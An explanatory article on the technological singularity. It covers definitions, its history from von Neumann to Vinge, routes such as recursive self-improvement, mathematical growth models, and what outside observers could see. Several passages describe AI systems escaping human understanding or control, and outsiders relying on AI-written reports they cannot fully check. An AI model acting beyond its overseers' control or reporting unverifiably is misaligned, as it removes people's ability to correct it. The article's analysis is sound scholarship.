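# Possible routes to a technological singularity, and whether it could be observed from outside

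## What a technological singularity is and how it might come about

A technological singularity is a hypothetical transition in which technological change becomes too fast or too fundamental for earlier models of the future to hold. In the best-known version, people build an artificial intelligence (AI) that designs machines better than they can, that AI designs an even better one, and soon humans can neither understand nor control what happens. Other versions begin with scanned human brains, networks of people and computers, or biological changes to humans. Whether any of this can happen is disputed, and the dispute is harder to follow because writers use "singularity" to mean at least three different things.

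### Three meanings of "singularity"

In the strictest sense, which comes from mathematics, a quantity has a finite-time singularity if it grows without limit before some fixed date. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, defines a singularity as an infinite change of an observable quantity in finite time. Exponential growth never qualifies, because its doubling time is constant and the quantity is still finite on every date. The growth has to be hyperbolic, meaning that the percentage growth rate rises as the quantity rises, and doubling times shrink towards zero at a finite date. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, make the same point and add that people still use "singularity" for any very rapid take-off. Hutter expects the laws of physics to rule out a strict singularity. He accepts an approximation, because a planet whose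 matter had all become the best possible computer would differ so much from today's that it would hardly matter that the change was finite.

An intelligence explosion is a hypothesized rapid rise in intelligence, far beyond the human level but not necessarily to infinity, that happens because systems able to design better systems do so. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do cognitive work across the human range at about the human level, and superintelligence is an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in nearly all domains. Definitions vary. Hutter counts anything at or above the human level as AGI. Genewein and colleagues put AGI at the level of the median person and say a superintelligence should beat tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010, and should need perhaps a tenth of the time.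 A program that outplays everyone at Go but can do nothing else is not a superintelligence by this definition.

A speed explosion is a rapid rise in computing speed, which may or may not increase intelligence. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993) doubted that a dog's mind running at very high speed would gain any human insight from a thousand years of dog life. He called minds that are merely fast "weakly superhuman" and used "strong superhumanity" for minds that are qualitatively better.

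A prediction horizon, finally, is the point beyond which present-day observers cannot forecast events, so it depends on the forecasters as much as on the technology. The idea is modelled on a black hole, whose event horizon lets nothing out. In *The Singularity Controversy*, Eden (2016) argues that the technological use of the word "singularity" comes from black holes and not from mathematics. Eden, who co-edited a volume of essays on the subject, found superintelligence, acceleration and discontinuity in every careful account of a singularity. But the physicist Eric Chaisson, who wrote for the volume, accepts the first two and rejects discontinuity, because he sees no reason on a cosmic scale to rank this step above earlier leaps in complexity.

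A toy example from Hutter shows how the meanings of "singularity" differ. In a world that consists only of chess, a best possible way to play exists (search every line to the end of the game), although no practical computer could carry it out. Suppose the perfect player has an intelligence of 1 and the best available program has intelligence *I* = *t* at time *t*, for times between 0 and 1. The program then improves steadily towards perfection, without any explosion. On a different scale, 1/(1 − *I*), the same program scores 10 at time 0.9, 100 at 0.99 and 1,000 at 0.999. This score grows without limit as *t* approaches 1, so the change of scale produces a finite-time singularity.

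Hutter doubts that this involves a real intelligence explosion, since the program at *t* + 0.001 is only slightly better than the program at *t*. There is also no prediction horizon, because the formula gives the score for every date in advance. But he allows that a tiny edge might decide who survives a contest between nearly perfect players, so the last small gains on a bounded scale could still matter a lot.

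An intelligence explosion could also happen without a finite-time singularity. Genewein and colleagues expect growth in any finite system to meet friction and level off in an S-curve long before it reaches infinity, but it could still level off far above the human level. A horizon could exist without either, because ordinary technology and politics can make the future unpredictable without superhuman minds.

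### From von Neumann to Vinge

The horizon was the first of these ideas to be called a "singularity". After John von Neumann, one of the founders of computing, died in February 1957, his friend Stanislaw Ulam (1958), in *John von Neumann*, recalled a conversation with him about the ever faster progress of technology. Ulam wrote that this progress seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", beyond which human affairs could not continue in their familiar form. He describes the conversation in one sentence, just after a remark about whether civilisation would go on valuing abstract science, and does not quote von Neumann or mention superhuman intelligence. Eden writes that von Neumann "forecasted" the singularity, which is more than Ulam reports.

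The idea of an "intelligence explosion" came from the British mathematician I. J. Good in 1965, in a passage that Vinge quotes at length. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, he argued, such a machine could design better machines, and an intelligence explosion would follow. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Good thought somebody would more likely than not build one before the end of the twentieth century, but nobody did.

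The mathematical sense entered the discussion of AI in 1985, when Ray Solomonoff considered what happens to growth once computers do the research that makes computers faster. In 1993, Vinge combined the word from Ulam with the mechanism from Good. He considered superhuman intelligence the essence of the singularity, and thought that without it the world would get only a glut of technical riches. He described the singularity as a point where "our models must be discarded", and said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030, which has not yet passed. Much of the later confusion starts with Vinge's combination of these ideas, because an argument for one of them is easy to mistake for an argument for all of them.

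### The routes

Vinge also listed ways the transition might come about. Hutter made another list in 2012, and Genewein and colleagues made a third in June 2026.

| Route | Vinge, 1993 | Hutter, 2012 | Genewein and colleagues, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software intelligence | "Awake" computers | Reasoning software, learning agents, artificial evolution | Scaling, paradigm shifts |
| AI that improves AI | A consequence of any route | Assumed throughout | A route of its own |
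| Networks and groups | Computer networks with their users | An awakening Internet | Collectives of AI agents |
| Uploaded brains | Absent | Listed | Absent |
| Human-computer interfaces | Listed | Absent; a passing stage | Absent |
| Biological enhancement | Listed | Thought unlikely to suffice | Absent |

Hutter divided Vinge's single entry for AI by method into programs that reason and plan from stored knowledge, agents that learn from experience, and artificial evolution, in which a population of programs varies and the better ones survive. By 2026 learning was so dominant that Genewein and colleagues take it for granted. Two of their four pathways are scaling, which means larger models, more data and more computing power, and paradigm shifts. A paradigm shift would replace the present recipe, in which developers train a large neural network to predict text and then tune it for particular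 uses, with something quite different. Only scaling has a past record to extrapolate from, and they regard true paradigm shifts as close to unpredictable.

Uploading relies on whole-brain emulation, a computer model of a particular brain detailed enough to reproduce its behaviour. Such a copy would start out no cleverer than the original, so Hutter lists uploading together with "subsequent improvement". Any intelligence explosion would have to come from that improvement.

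In Vinge's version of the network route, a large network, together with its users, might "wake up" as a superhuman entity. His evidence was modest. He thought the computer systems of 1993 would break down under their own complexity without the advice that administrators got from Usenet, an early system of online discussion groups. Genewein and colleagues describe a version in which many AGI agents split up a problem, specialise, and coordinate through a market or a central planner, much as people do in a firm. The group outperforms any member without the network waking up and without any single agent being a genius. This version relies on collective intelligence, the problem-solving ability of a group as distinct from that of its members. Researchers can at least try to measure that ability, but it is hard to see how they would measure waking up.

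Vinge thought that amplifying human intelligence was very likely easier than building AI from scratch, because the hardest development problems are already solved in humans. Hutter disagreed, writing that physical and biological limits probably prevent drugs or genetic engineering from producing a singularity. He thought computer interfaces would help only for a time. Because a biological brain has a bounded capacity, the artificial part of an augmented mind would do all the growing and eventually make the brain superfluous.

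The third list starts from a point where AGI already exists, so it doesn't cover how to get there, and Genewein and colleagues call their mapping likely incomplete. The list therefore shouldn't be taken as a rejection of uploads or enhancement. Hutter is one of the paper's fourteen authors. Most of the others work at Google DeepMind, an AI laboratory, and the routes on the list are the ones such a laboratory can pursue.

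The 2026 list adds recursive self-improvement as a separate route, in which AI systems improve AI systems and the improved systems repeat the process. Genewein and colleagues distinguish three mechanisms. A system may write better code or design better chips for its successor. It may produce data from which the successor learns, as the game program AlphaZero did when it reached superhuman chess by training on its own games. Or a group of agents may specialise and use the resources this saves for more agents and finer specialisation. Genewein and colleagues think weak forms of the loop, with people still in it, are arguably at work already. They leave open whether a fully automatic loop would keep accelerating or stall.

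The routes can also reinforce one another, as Genewein and colleagues illustrate with research effort. Economists estimated in 2020 that keeping computer chips improving at their long-run rate took about 18 times as many researchers as in the 1970s. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective computing power (better chips, more spending and more efficient programs, multiplied together) grows roughly tenfold a year. If software could do such research, a little more than a year of that growth would allow 18 times as many artificial researchers to run at the same cost. Scaling would then supply the researchers, and they might find the next paradigm or a cheaper way to run themselves. Genewein and colleagues concede that this calculation is generous, because part of the tenfold growth is extra spending. It also leaves out the time that experiments and factories take.

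Vinge also expected advances in AI and in human amplification to be useful to each other. Eden treats the two as rivals in a race, and considers them so different that using a single word for both has damaged the debate, since people usually see superintelligent machines as a threat to humanity but superintelligent descendants as its triumph.

### Outsiders, insiders and the problem of recognition

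In Hutter's terminology, an outsider is an ordinary, unaccelerated human who watches the transition without taking part, and an insider is a software intelligence that takes part in it. Some routes to a singularity make this distinction less clear. For example, a person who hands over more and more of their thinking to an implant would gradually become an insider.

Hutter needed the two terms because he was extending a 2010 analysis by the philosopher David Chalmers. Chalmers had argued that the case for an explosion doesn't require first defining intelligence. He reasoned that some cognitive capacities go together with intelligence and might explode, so intelligence might explode too. Hutter mostly agreed, but wanted to know what anyone would observe. He asked, "If neither insiders nor outsiders experience an intelligence explosion, has one actually happened?" A very advanced software society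 might look like random noise to outsiders, and if everything inside it sped up uniformly, the inhabitants might feel no change.

People might not be able to tell that the transition was happening. In July 2026 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said that the world was now in the singularity, but he also described a single exponential curve without a decisive tipping point. An exponential curve does not become infinite in finite time, so he must have meant something else by the word. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has said that humanity is in the foothills of the singularity. Vinge had warned that the decisive step might surprise even the researchers who took it. Genewein and colleagues doubt that people would necessarily recognise a superintelligence if they were given one, because everyday tasks would not reveal it and no practical test yet measures general ability above the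 human level. Eden lists among his open questions whether anyone can prove that AI systems are becoming more intelligent at all.

Several kinds of evidence bear on how a singularity might come about and whether outsiders could observe it. Mathematical models show which assumptions lead to a finite-time singularity and which to a plateau, and thought experiments explore what an outsider or an insider would perceive if the assumptions held. Experiments with AI agents, brains and groups test on a small scale whether the routes work. Records of economic growth help to establish whether comparable accelerations have happened before. Measurements from AI laboratories bear on whether one is under way now, though the laboratories often assess their own work. Astronomers who search for advanced civilisations would be the most complete outsiders, since no human would have taken part in the transition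 they observed.

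## Mathematical models of self-improvement

The simplest model of a technological singularity needs only arithmetic. Suppose researchers take two years to double the speed of computers, and AI systems running on those computers then take over the research. Machines that run twice as fast do two years' work in one, so the next doubling takes one year and the one after that takes six months. The intervals 2, 1, 0.5, 0.25 and so on add up to 4, so computing speed becomes infinite after four years. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, traces the argument to Solomonoff's 1985 article and quotes a short version that the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote in 1996. Hutter considers it the most compelling argument for a singularity. He also notes the oddity that, if the argument is right, Moore's law (the regular doubling of computing power) predicts its own breakdown through acceleration, rather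 than through the slowdown people usually expect.

The sum is correct, so any error has to be in the assumptions. The AI systems must be able to do all of the research, not just most of it. Each doubling must take two subjective years, meaning years of work as the machines experience them, however many doublings came before. Experiments, chip factories and everything else needed to make a faster computer must speed up at the same rate as the thinking. Physical limits must not prevent any of this. On this schedule the tenth doubling takes about a day and a half and the twentieth takes two minutes. The thirtieth would require designing, building and installing a new generation of hardware in about a tenth of a second, which is less time than light needs to travel once around the Earth.

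The singularity does not require speed to double exactly with each generation, however. If the *n*th generation of machines were *n*² times as fast as the first, the intervals would add up to only 3.3 years. If it were *n* times as fast, the sum would grow without limit and the singularity would never arrive. The roboticist Hans Moravec worked out roughly where the boundary between these two cases lies, according to *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026).

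### The growth equation

A more general model lets the strength of the feedback vary. Let *I* be the capability of the AI systems, however one measures it, and suppose that

d*I*/d*t* = *c* · *I*^*k*

The left-hand side is the rate at which capability grows, *c* sets the overall pace, and *k* is the strength of the feedback. If *k* is 1, doubling capability doubles the rate of progress, and growth is exponential. If *k* is less than 1, doubling capability less than doubles the rate of progress. If *k* is greater than 1, doubling capability more than doubles the rate of progress, and capability becomes infinite at a finite time, which is 1/(*c*(*k* − 1)) for a starting level of 1. In the table, *c* is 0.5 and time is in years.

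| *k* | After 1 year | After 10 years | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.56 | 12.25 | Grows as the square of time |
| 0.9 | 1.63 | 58 | Slower than any exponential |
| 1 | 1.65 | 148 | Exponential |
| 1.1 | 1.67 | 1,024 | Infinite at year 20 |
| 2 | 2 | Already infinite | Infinite at year 2 |

Solomonoff's argument is the case *k* = 2, because speed counts twice in it. A faster machine gains more from each doubling, and it also finishes the doubling sooner. (The equation reaches infinity after 2.9 years instead of 4, since it lets the researchers use every small gain at once and doesn't make them wait for a complete doubling.)

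Early data may be a poor guide to later growth. The process with *k* = 0.9 never becomes exponential, while the one with *k* = 1.1 becomes infinite. Yet after a year (the first column of numbers) they differ by only about 2.5 per cent, which is less than the error in most measurements of AI capability.

Feedback need not follow a power of *I*. If the rate of growth is proportional to *I* log *I*, capability grows as the exponential of an exponential, which is faster than any exponential but finite on every date. Powers alone can't produce such growth, because any *k* above 1 leads to a singularity. Growth of this kind occupies only a narrow band among continuous models, but *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* also argues that continuous models are misleading here. Developers train a model, use it to help build the next one, and then train that, so the loop proceeds in steps that each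 take time.

If *k* = 2 again but the AI systems improve themselves only once a year, capability rises from 1 to 1.5, then 2.6, 6.1, 24 and 324 after five years, and to about 53,000 after six. This growth is extraordinarily fast, but capability never becomes infinite, because only a finite number of steps happen before any given date and each adds a finite amount. The same holds for any feedback, however strong, as long as the generation time (the time needed to go once round the loop) stays above some positive minimum.

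A finite-time singularity therefore needs generation times that shrink towards zero quickly enough to fit infinitely many generations into a finite period. If the *n*th generation takes 1/*n* years, no amount of improvement per generation will produce one. If it takes 1/*n*^1.01 years, a singularity follows even when the *n*th generation adds only 1/*n* to capability. Whether a singularity occurs thus depends almost entirely on how quickly generation times shrink, rather than on how much each generation improves. It seems very unlikely that anybody could cut the time for training an AI model or building a chip arbitrarily close to zero. But an intelligence explosion that multiplied capability by 53,000 in six years, as in the yearly example, would be alarming even without a mathematical singularity.

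### Chalmers's argument and the proportionality thesis

These equations describe what would follow if AI systems fed back on their own development with a given strength. Chalmers tried to show that strong feedback should be expected, with an argument whose premises an opponent could accept or reject one at a time. He writes "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" for one as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. His premises are:

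1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

The time limits are generous, with "before long" meaning within centuries and "soon after" meaning within decades. Every premise also has an exception for what Chalmers calls defeaters, which stop systems from using their abilities. Examples include a nuclear war and a decision to stop building better machines.

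Chalmers supports the first premise with arguments from whole-brain emulation and evolution. If the brain is a machine, people should eventually be able to emulate it, and if evolution could produce human intelligence without foresight, engineers who can plan should manage it faster. He bases the second premise on extendible methods, which developers can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Machine learning looks extendible because developers can improve the algorithm or train for longer, but emulation alone doesn't because a copied brain is no more intelligent than the original.

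The third premise is the one that implies an explosion. If the first AI+ is better than its creator by some amount δ, and every later system can build a successor that improves on it by at least δ, the sequence will eventually pass any given level of intelligence. If δ is a 10 per cent gain and a superintelligence has to be 100 times as intelligent as a human, 49 generations are enough. Chalmers bases the assumption of continued improvement on his proportionality thesis, which holds that an increase in intelligence always brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems.

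Under the thesis, intelligence grows exponentially from one generation to the next, but it reaches a singularity in finite time only if the generations also get shorter. Chalmers gets his strict singularity by adding Solomonoff's speed-up. If each machine needs two subjective years to build a successor that is twice as fast and 10 per cent more intelligent, infinitely many generations fit into four calendar years.

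The computer scientist Drew McDermott objected that the gains might shrink. If the first generation gains 10 per cent, the second 5 per cent, the third 2.5 per cent and so on, even infinitely many improvements will never produce a system more than about 21 per cent better than the original. Chalmers answered in *The Singularity: A Reply* that his definitions rule this out, since every step in the sequence has to be at least δ. This keeps the argument valid, but McDermott can still deny that each system will be able to build a successor that much better than itself. Chalmers more or less agrees, and says that the success of his argument may depend largely on whether the proportionality thesis is true. He was mildly disappointed that none of the 26 commentaries on his article had focused on it.

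The same reply includes a parody that a teacher in one of Chalmers's audiences suggested. It defines a superteacher as someone who surpasses all existing teachers at teaching. Since training teachers is a kind of teaching, a superteacher could train even better teachers, and a "teaching explosion" would follow. Nobody expects such an explosion, and Chalmers thinks the likely flaw is that a teacher who is 10 per cent better doesn't turn out pupils who are 10 per cent better at teaching, perhaps because pupils' brains impose a limit. Designing machines may be different, since a designer can replace the machine's "brain" as well as instruct it, but that has to be argued.

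### Thorstad's objections

Chalmers's main evidence for the thesis was a comparison between Alan Turing and an average person. He suggested that their design abilities differ modestly, yet Turing designed a computer and the average person would have designed nothing important. Thorstad (2024) objects in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that this comparison covers only the very beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries had yet to be made, so it tells us little about the fortieth round of improvement. Thorstad adds that it treats intelligence and design ability as the same thing, although many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was and much worse at designing computers. And if the thesis is about design ability, Turing's machines should have had some too, but it's not obvious that they could design anything.

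This seems right, and it leaves the proportionality thesis with very little direct support, though it doesn't show that the thesis is false. Thorstad also argues for doubting the thesis on the grounds that nearly all research gets harder as it goes on. A billion dollars of drug research (adjusted for inflation) led to more than forty approved drugs in the United States in the 1950s, but to less than one by the 2000s. Spending on agricultural research in rich countries rose by more than 60 per cent between 1971 and 1991, while growth in crop yields fell by 15 per cent. Thorstad attributes this to the problems rather than the researchers, so AI systems doing research would face it too.

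In a model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, reaches a thousand times its original level at 17.9 months, and becomes infinite at 18 months. Thorstad also thinks that claims like this start with a low probability, and that raising that probability takes many excellent reasons, not a few suggestive ones.

Tom Davidson and a co-author responded in *Rebooting the Singularity*. They separate a weak version of the hypothesis from a strong one and argue that the weak version is much better supported, much less vulnerable to the objections, and nearly as worrying for AI safety. They also defend strong growth with a model and data on progress in machine learning. Splitting the hypothesis seems fair, because much of Thorstad's case is against sustained hyperbolic growth over many orders of magnitude. But it doesn't settle the dispute about strong growth, which depends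 on how quickly research gets harder, a rate that can be estimated.

### Estimating the returns to research

Economists who model research often start from an equation introduced by Charles Jones in 1995. Let *A* be the level of technology and *L* the number of researchers. Then

d*A*/d*t* = δ · *L*^λ · *A*^(1 − β)

Here δ is a researcher's productivity (unrelated to Chalmers's δ). The exponent λ, which is at most 1, accounts for researchers duplicating one another's work. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If the number of human researchers is fixed and β is above zero, growth is slower than exponential.

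AI changes this because technology can now produce researchers. Suppose *A* is the efficiency of AI software, and doubling it lets the same computers run twice as many artificial researchers. *L* is then proportional to *A*, and the exponent on *A*, which is the *k* of the growth equation, becomes 1 + λ − β. When λ is larger than β, *k* exceeds 1 and the model has a singularity. This can happen even if ideas get harder to find, as long as they don't get harder too fast.

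Thorstad's own best example shows that research can get much harder without getting too hard to sustain an explosion. He cites the eighteenfold rise in the research effort behind computer chips, which economists measured from 1971 to 2014. Over the same period, at one doubling every two years, chips improved about three-million-fold. Research effort doubled a little over four times while chip performance doubled more than twenty-one times. During steady growth, the ratio of performance doublings to effort doublings equals λ/β, which is about 5 here. If the supply of researchers had grown in proportion to chip performance, as it might with AI researchers, these returns would have been easily enough for hyperbolic growth. Although Moore's law is a standard illustration of diminishing returns, on this model it counts in favour of an explosion.

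That number may not be a reliable guide, because it comes from a period when research effort grew by about 7 per cent a year. In the scenario of interest, effort would grow many times faster, and a ratio measured over decades of gradual growth may not hold. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* adds that more researchers speed up progress only if the work can be divided into different useful tasks that can be done at the same time and then combined. The standard models assume that this remains possible without limit, so that each doubling of the workforce brings the same proportional gain, whether from ten researchers to twenty or from ten billion to twenty billion. The author considers this implausible, but still thinks automated research would probably produce an explosion.

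Chips and software also can't be treated in isolation, because progress in one makes research in the other more productive. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models a network of research sectors, combining this technological feedback with an economic feedback loop in which higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if the two together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, fully automating software research and automating 5 per cent of research in the other sectors leads to a singularity within six years.

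The six years run from the full automation of software research, which nobody has achieved, to the singularity, the point at which the equations break down, so they shouldn't be read as a forecast. The 5 per cent figure is surprising because it suggests that sectors which barely qualify as automated can still matter a great deal. In a survey of economic models, Trammell and Korinek give research a less central role. They find that automating production, so that machines can build more machines, would by itself raise growth dramatically. Automating research would speed up the transformation but might not be enough to cause it. A loop that runs through production has to wait for factories to be built, and would look quite different from one confined to software.

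### Scarce computing power

AI research requires both ideas and experiments, and the experiments need computing power. Whether a shortage of computing power would stop the self-improvement loop depends on how well extra thinking can replace extra experiments.

Suppose a laboratory's research output is the geometric mean of its thinking and its computing power. A thousand times as many researchers with the same computers would then produce about 32 times as much research. If output is instead the harmonic mean, which stays close to the smaller of the two numbers, neither a thousandfold nor a millionfold increase in researchers would double it. In the first case, a software-only loop can still accelerate if the returns to research are high enough. In the second, the loop eventually stops accelerating, and the hardware then sets the pace of research. Economists measure this difference by the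 elasticity of substitution, which is 1 for the geometric mean and 0.5 for the harmonic mean. Because the outcome changes as the elasticity falls below 1, a fairly small error in estimating it can change the prediction from explosive growth to a plateau.

Better software raises the ceiling if it keeps reducing the computing power each experiment needs, because a fixed stock of computers can then run more experiments every year. But if researchers can learn what they need only from experiments on the largest models, the ceiling stays roughly where it was.

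Thorstad describes a more general version of the bottleneck. If nine-tenths of a process becomes infinitely fast and the rest stays the same, the whole process becomes only ten times faster. Davidson and colleagues reply, in effect, that the remaining tenth can also speed up. In their model, bottlenecks don't prevent explosive growth if automation spreads to new tasks fast enough. Both statements are true, so the speed at which the last few tasks are automated is more informative than the share of tasks automated today.

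Current AI agents may be helping mainly with the easier tasks. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) starts from the common observation that agents contribute to frontier research on their own but pick only its low-hanging fruit. It compares an agent that helps to optimise an algorithm with a robot that helps to pick apples. In this analogy, the number of apples picked is a poor measure of the strength of the feedback, because a robot might pick most of this year's crop and still do little for the fruit at the top of the tree, which people have to reach before the harvest can grow. Whether λ exceeds β depends on whether the robots' reach is improving faster than the remaining apples are getting harder to reach, which is difficult to determine from a few years of data.

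### What grows?

So far "capability" has been left undefined. In the economic models it usually means the efficiency of software. Efficiency has a natural unit, because a program that needs half as much computing power to do the same job is clearly twice as efficient. But *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* points out that such a model describes an explosion in the amount of AI labour, with more and more artificial researchers who are each as able as before. This is different from an explosion in intelligence, and the model may underestimate what would happen, since AI systems could also work on making themselves more intelligent.

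Intelligence has no natural unit, so it can be unclear whether it is growing quickly or slowly. Chess programs, for example, have improved roughly linearly when measured by Elo rating. The Elo scale is logarithmic, and every extra 400 points multiplies a player's odds against a fixed opponent by ten. A program that gains 100 points a year therefore improves its odds exponentially, by about 78 per cent a year.

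This affects one of Thorstad's main arguments. He cites a survey of five areas (chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and the modelling of oil reservoirs) in which exponential growth in computing power brought only linear gains in performance. The results for chess and Go are in Elo, so they could as easily be reported as exponential gains. The other three don't have that problem, although percentage scores have a maximum and so can't grow exponentially for long. Thorstad's case against the opposite extreme, that intelligence is proportional to hardware, is stronger. The number of transistors on the best chips rose about 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, and anyone who holds that view has to explain in what sense computers became 33 million times more intelligent. Genewein and colleagues think continued exponential growth in effective computing power could bring linear growth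 in capabilities, exponential growth, or anything in between.

Chalmers also admits that for any measure of intelligence on which his argument works, there is almost certainly another, perhaps a logarithmic one, on which it fails. He therefore allows only measures that match our intuitions about intelligence, but this is hard to apply to systems far beyond anything we have intuitions about. Another version of his argument avoids defining intelligence. It requires one ability that amplifies itself, such as programming, and a second that people care about and that increases with the first. This version is an improvement, but it still needs a scale for measuring programming ability.

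The most ambitious attempt to provide one is the measure of universal intelligence that Hutter developed with Shane Legg in 2007. They define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An environment here is anything an agent can interact with and receive rewards from, like a game, a maze or a stock market. The intelligence of an agent π is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−*K*(μ)) · *V*(π, μ)

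where the sum runs over every computable environment μ. *V* is the total reward, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, that the agent can expect in that environment. *K* is the length in bits of the shortest program that reproduces the environment, so simple environments count for more than complicated ones. An environment that takes ten more bits to describe gets about a thousandth of the weight. The weights add up to no more than 1, and Υ therefore lies between 0 and 1 for every agent. A chess program that can do nothing else scores close to zero, which is what one would want from a measure of general intelligence.

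AIXI is the agent with the highest possible score. Roughly, it considers every computable environment that fits what it has observed so far, gives more weight to the simpler ones, and chooses the action with the highest expected reward. No computer can run AIXI, because that would take infinite computing power, but it serves as an upper bound, as perfect play does in chess. Nobody can calculate Υ exactly either, because there is no general procedure for finding the shortest program. The weights also depend somewhat on the choice of programming language. Researchers can therefore use the measure to prove things about superintelligence, but not to track the progress of an actual AI system.

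In Hutter's chess example, a change of scale was enough to turn steady improvement into a singularity, although he notes that an upper bound seems at face value to make an intelligence explosion impossible. Whether the growth equation produces a singularity also depends on the scale. With *k* = 2 and *c* = 0.5, capability *I* is 1/(1 − 0.5*t*), which becomes infinite at year 2. On the scale *J* = 1 − 1/*I*, which ranks every system in the same order, the same growth is *J* = 0.5*t*, a straight line that reaches 1 in year 2. A logarithmic scale would not remove the singularity, since the logarithm of a quantity that goes to infinity also goes to infinity, but a scale with a maximum does.

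A claim that intelligence will become infinite by some date is therefore partly a claim about the scale. The systems' actual abilities, such as how fast they can design a chip or which problems they can solve that no human can, don't depend on the scale. How far those abilities could exceed ours depends more on how close humans are to the maximum than on whether one exists. If people are far below the bound, AI systems could become incomprehensibly better than humans while Υ slowly approaches 1. If people are already near-optimal at achieving their goals, machines with enormous computing power would be more intelligent, but not incomprehensibly so. Hutter doubts that people are near-optimal and sees no good argument that they would be, but he can't rule it out.

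### Physical limits on computation

Computing speed does have a natural unit, operations per second, and physics limits it. In 2000 the physicist Seth Lloyd calculated that quantum mechanics limits a one-kilogram computer to about 5 × 10^50 elementary operations per second, assuming that its entire mass becomes energy and all of that energy goes into computing. No engineer could build such a computer, but the figure gives an idea of how much faster computers could become. Hutter quotes estimates of 10^15 to 10^16 operations per second for the human brain. If the two kinds of operation are roughly comparable, the limit is about 115 doublings above the brain's speed. Hutter assumes that Moore's law gives one doubling every 18 months, and at that rate they would take about 170 years. On Yudkowsky's schedule they would all take place within four years, but the last would have to be finished in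 less time than light takes to cross a proton.

Heat sets a tighter limit for ordinary computers. Erasing one bit of information at room temperature releases at least 3 × 10^−21 joules, as the physicist Rolf Landauer showed in 1961. A one-gigawatt data centre therefore can't erase more than about 3.5 × 10^29 bits per second. Computers that avoid erasing information could in principle get around this limit, but nobody has built a practical one.

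Both limits rule out a finite-time singularity in computing speed for a fixed amount of matter, which Hutter calls an inward explosion. An outward explosion, in which ever more matter becomes computers, could continue for longer, but it could not expand faster than light and would end when the accessible matter ran out. We can infer little from either limit about whether machines could become a million times faster than brains. Chalmers thinks human thought is unlikely to be anywhere near what physics permits, and the numbers support his view.

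The first obstacles are much closer to present technology. Thorstad points out that the best transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom, that circuits overheat if engineers push too much energy through them, and that a new chip factory costs billions of dollars. An AI system that found a way past one of these obstacles would still have to wait for someone to build the factory. On the step-by-step model, that wait determines how long hyperbolic growth can last.

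## Arguments about what an outside observer would see

Outsiders would most easily notice an explosion by its factories, which might also hold it back. Hutter begins his account of the outside view with factories where robots will make the hardware, as they already do today. The insiders (the software intelligences taking part) will send out blueprints for better computers and for better machines to build them. Unaccelerated humans will contribute less and less, because they think too slowly and not well enough. Soon they will only be able to watch "some massive but incomprehensible transformation of matter going on".

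What outsiders see next depends on whether the insiders build better computers from the same matter (an inward explosion) or turn more and more matter into computers (an outward one). Outsiders would mostly find an inward explosion confusing, but an outward one would put them in danger. Both processes are under way, since people build more and faster computers every year, and Hutter expects external constraints to decide which goes faster.

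### Recordings and the growing lag

Hutter thinks outsiders would lose track of an inward explosion in stages. At first they could follow events as they happened. Once the insiders became too fast, outsiders could record them and study the recordings in slow motion, but they would fall further and further behind. Eventually the recording equipment would also fail to keep up, leaving only coarse statistical and thermodynamic measurements, such as the computer's temperature or power use. Those might still show that something physically extreme was coming, but Hutter doubts that anybody outside would connect it with intelligence any more.

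If the insiders live 1,000 times faster than people do, they live through about 2.7 years in each outside day. A historian outside who watches recordings of their lives at normal human speed, without sleeping, needs 2.7 years to watch one day's recordings. After ten years, the historian has watched the recordings from about the first 3.7 days, while the insiders have lived through 10,000 years.

On Yudkowsky's schedule, in which speed doubles after every two subjective years, this lag would stay small for a long time. The machines start at human speed, and after three and three-quarter years only eight subjective years have passed for them. They pass 1,000 times human speed about a day and a half before the formula reaches infinity. Outsiders could therefore follow nearly the whole transition in close to real time, then lose track of it within days.

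The lag limits how much detail outsiders can know, but they can still follow the outline as long as somebody can write summaries. Historians usually work from accounts of events, without watching everything again. When 2.7 years pass inside for each day outside, a decent account of them fits into one book, which a person can read in a day. Summaries would also work at much higher speeds, with less detail. Vinge once imagined a mind that runs a million times faster than its keepers. At that rate, a day outside is about 2,700 years inside, so the day's book would cover a period as long as the one from roughly Homer's time to now.

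It is harder to say who would write these reports. A thousand people could get through each outside day's recordings in a day, but each would watch one inside day without having seen the ones before it. Software could do the job if it ran nearly as fast as the insiders, but outsiders would then depend on reports they could not fully check. They could still audit those reports by picking a few days at random and watching them in full. Physicists at particle colliders face a similar problem, since automatic filters discard almost all collisions before anyone looks at them.

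Outsiders might lose the ability to record everything that happens inside before they lose the ability to study the records. If one insider's experience takes up a megabyte per subjective second, a million insiders running at 1,000 times human speed would fill a million gigabytes every second. It would take less storage to save the computer's state periodically, log every input, and rerun any interesting stretch later on a slower machine. This only works while outsiders have a machine large enough to hold the whole society. In an inward explosion they might not, because the insiders' hardware would soon be far more compact than anything outside.

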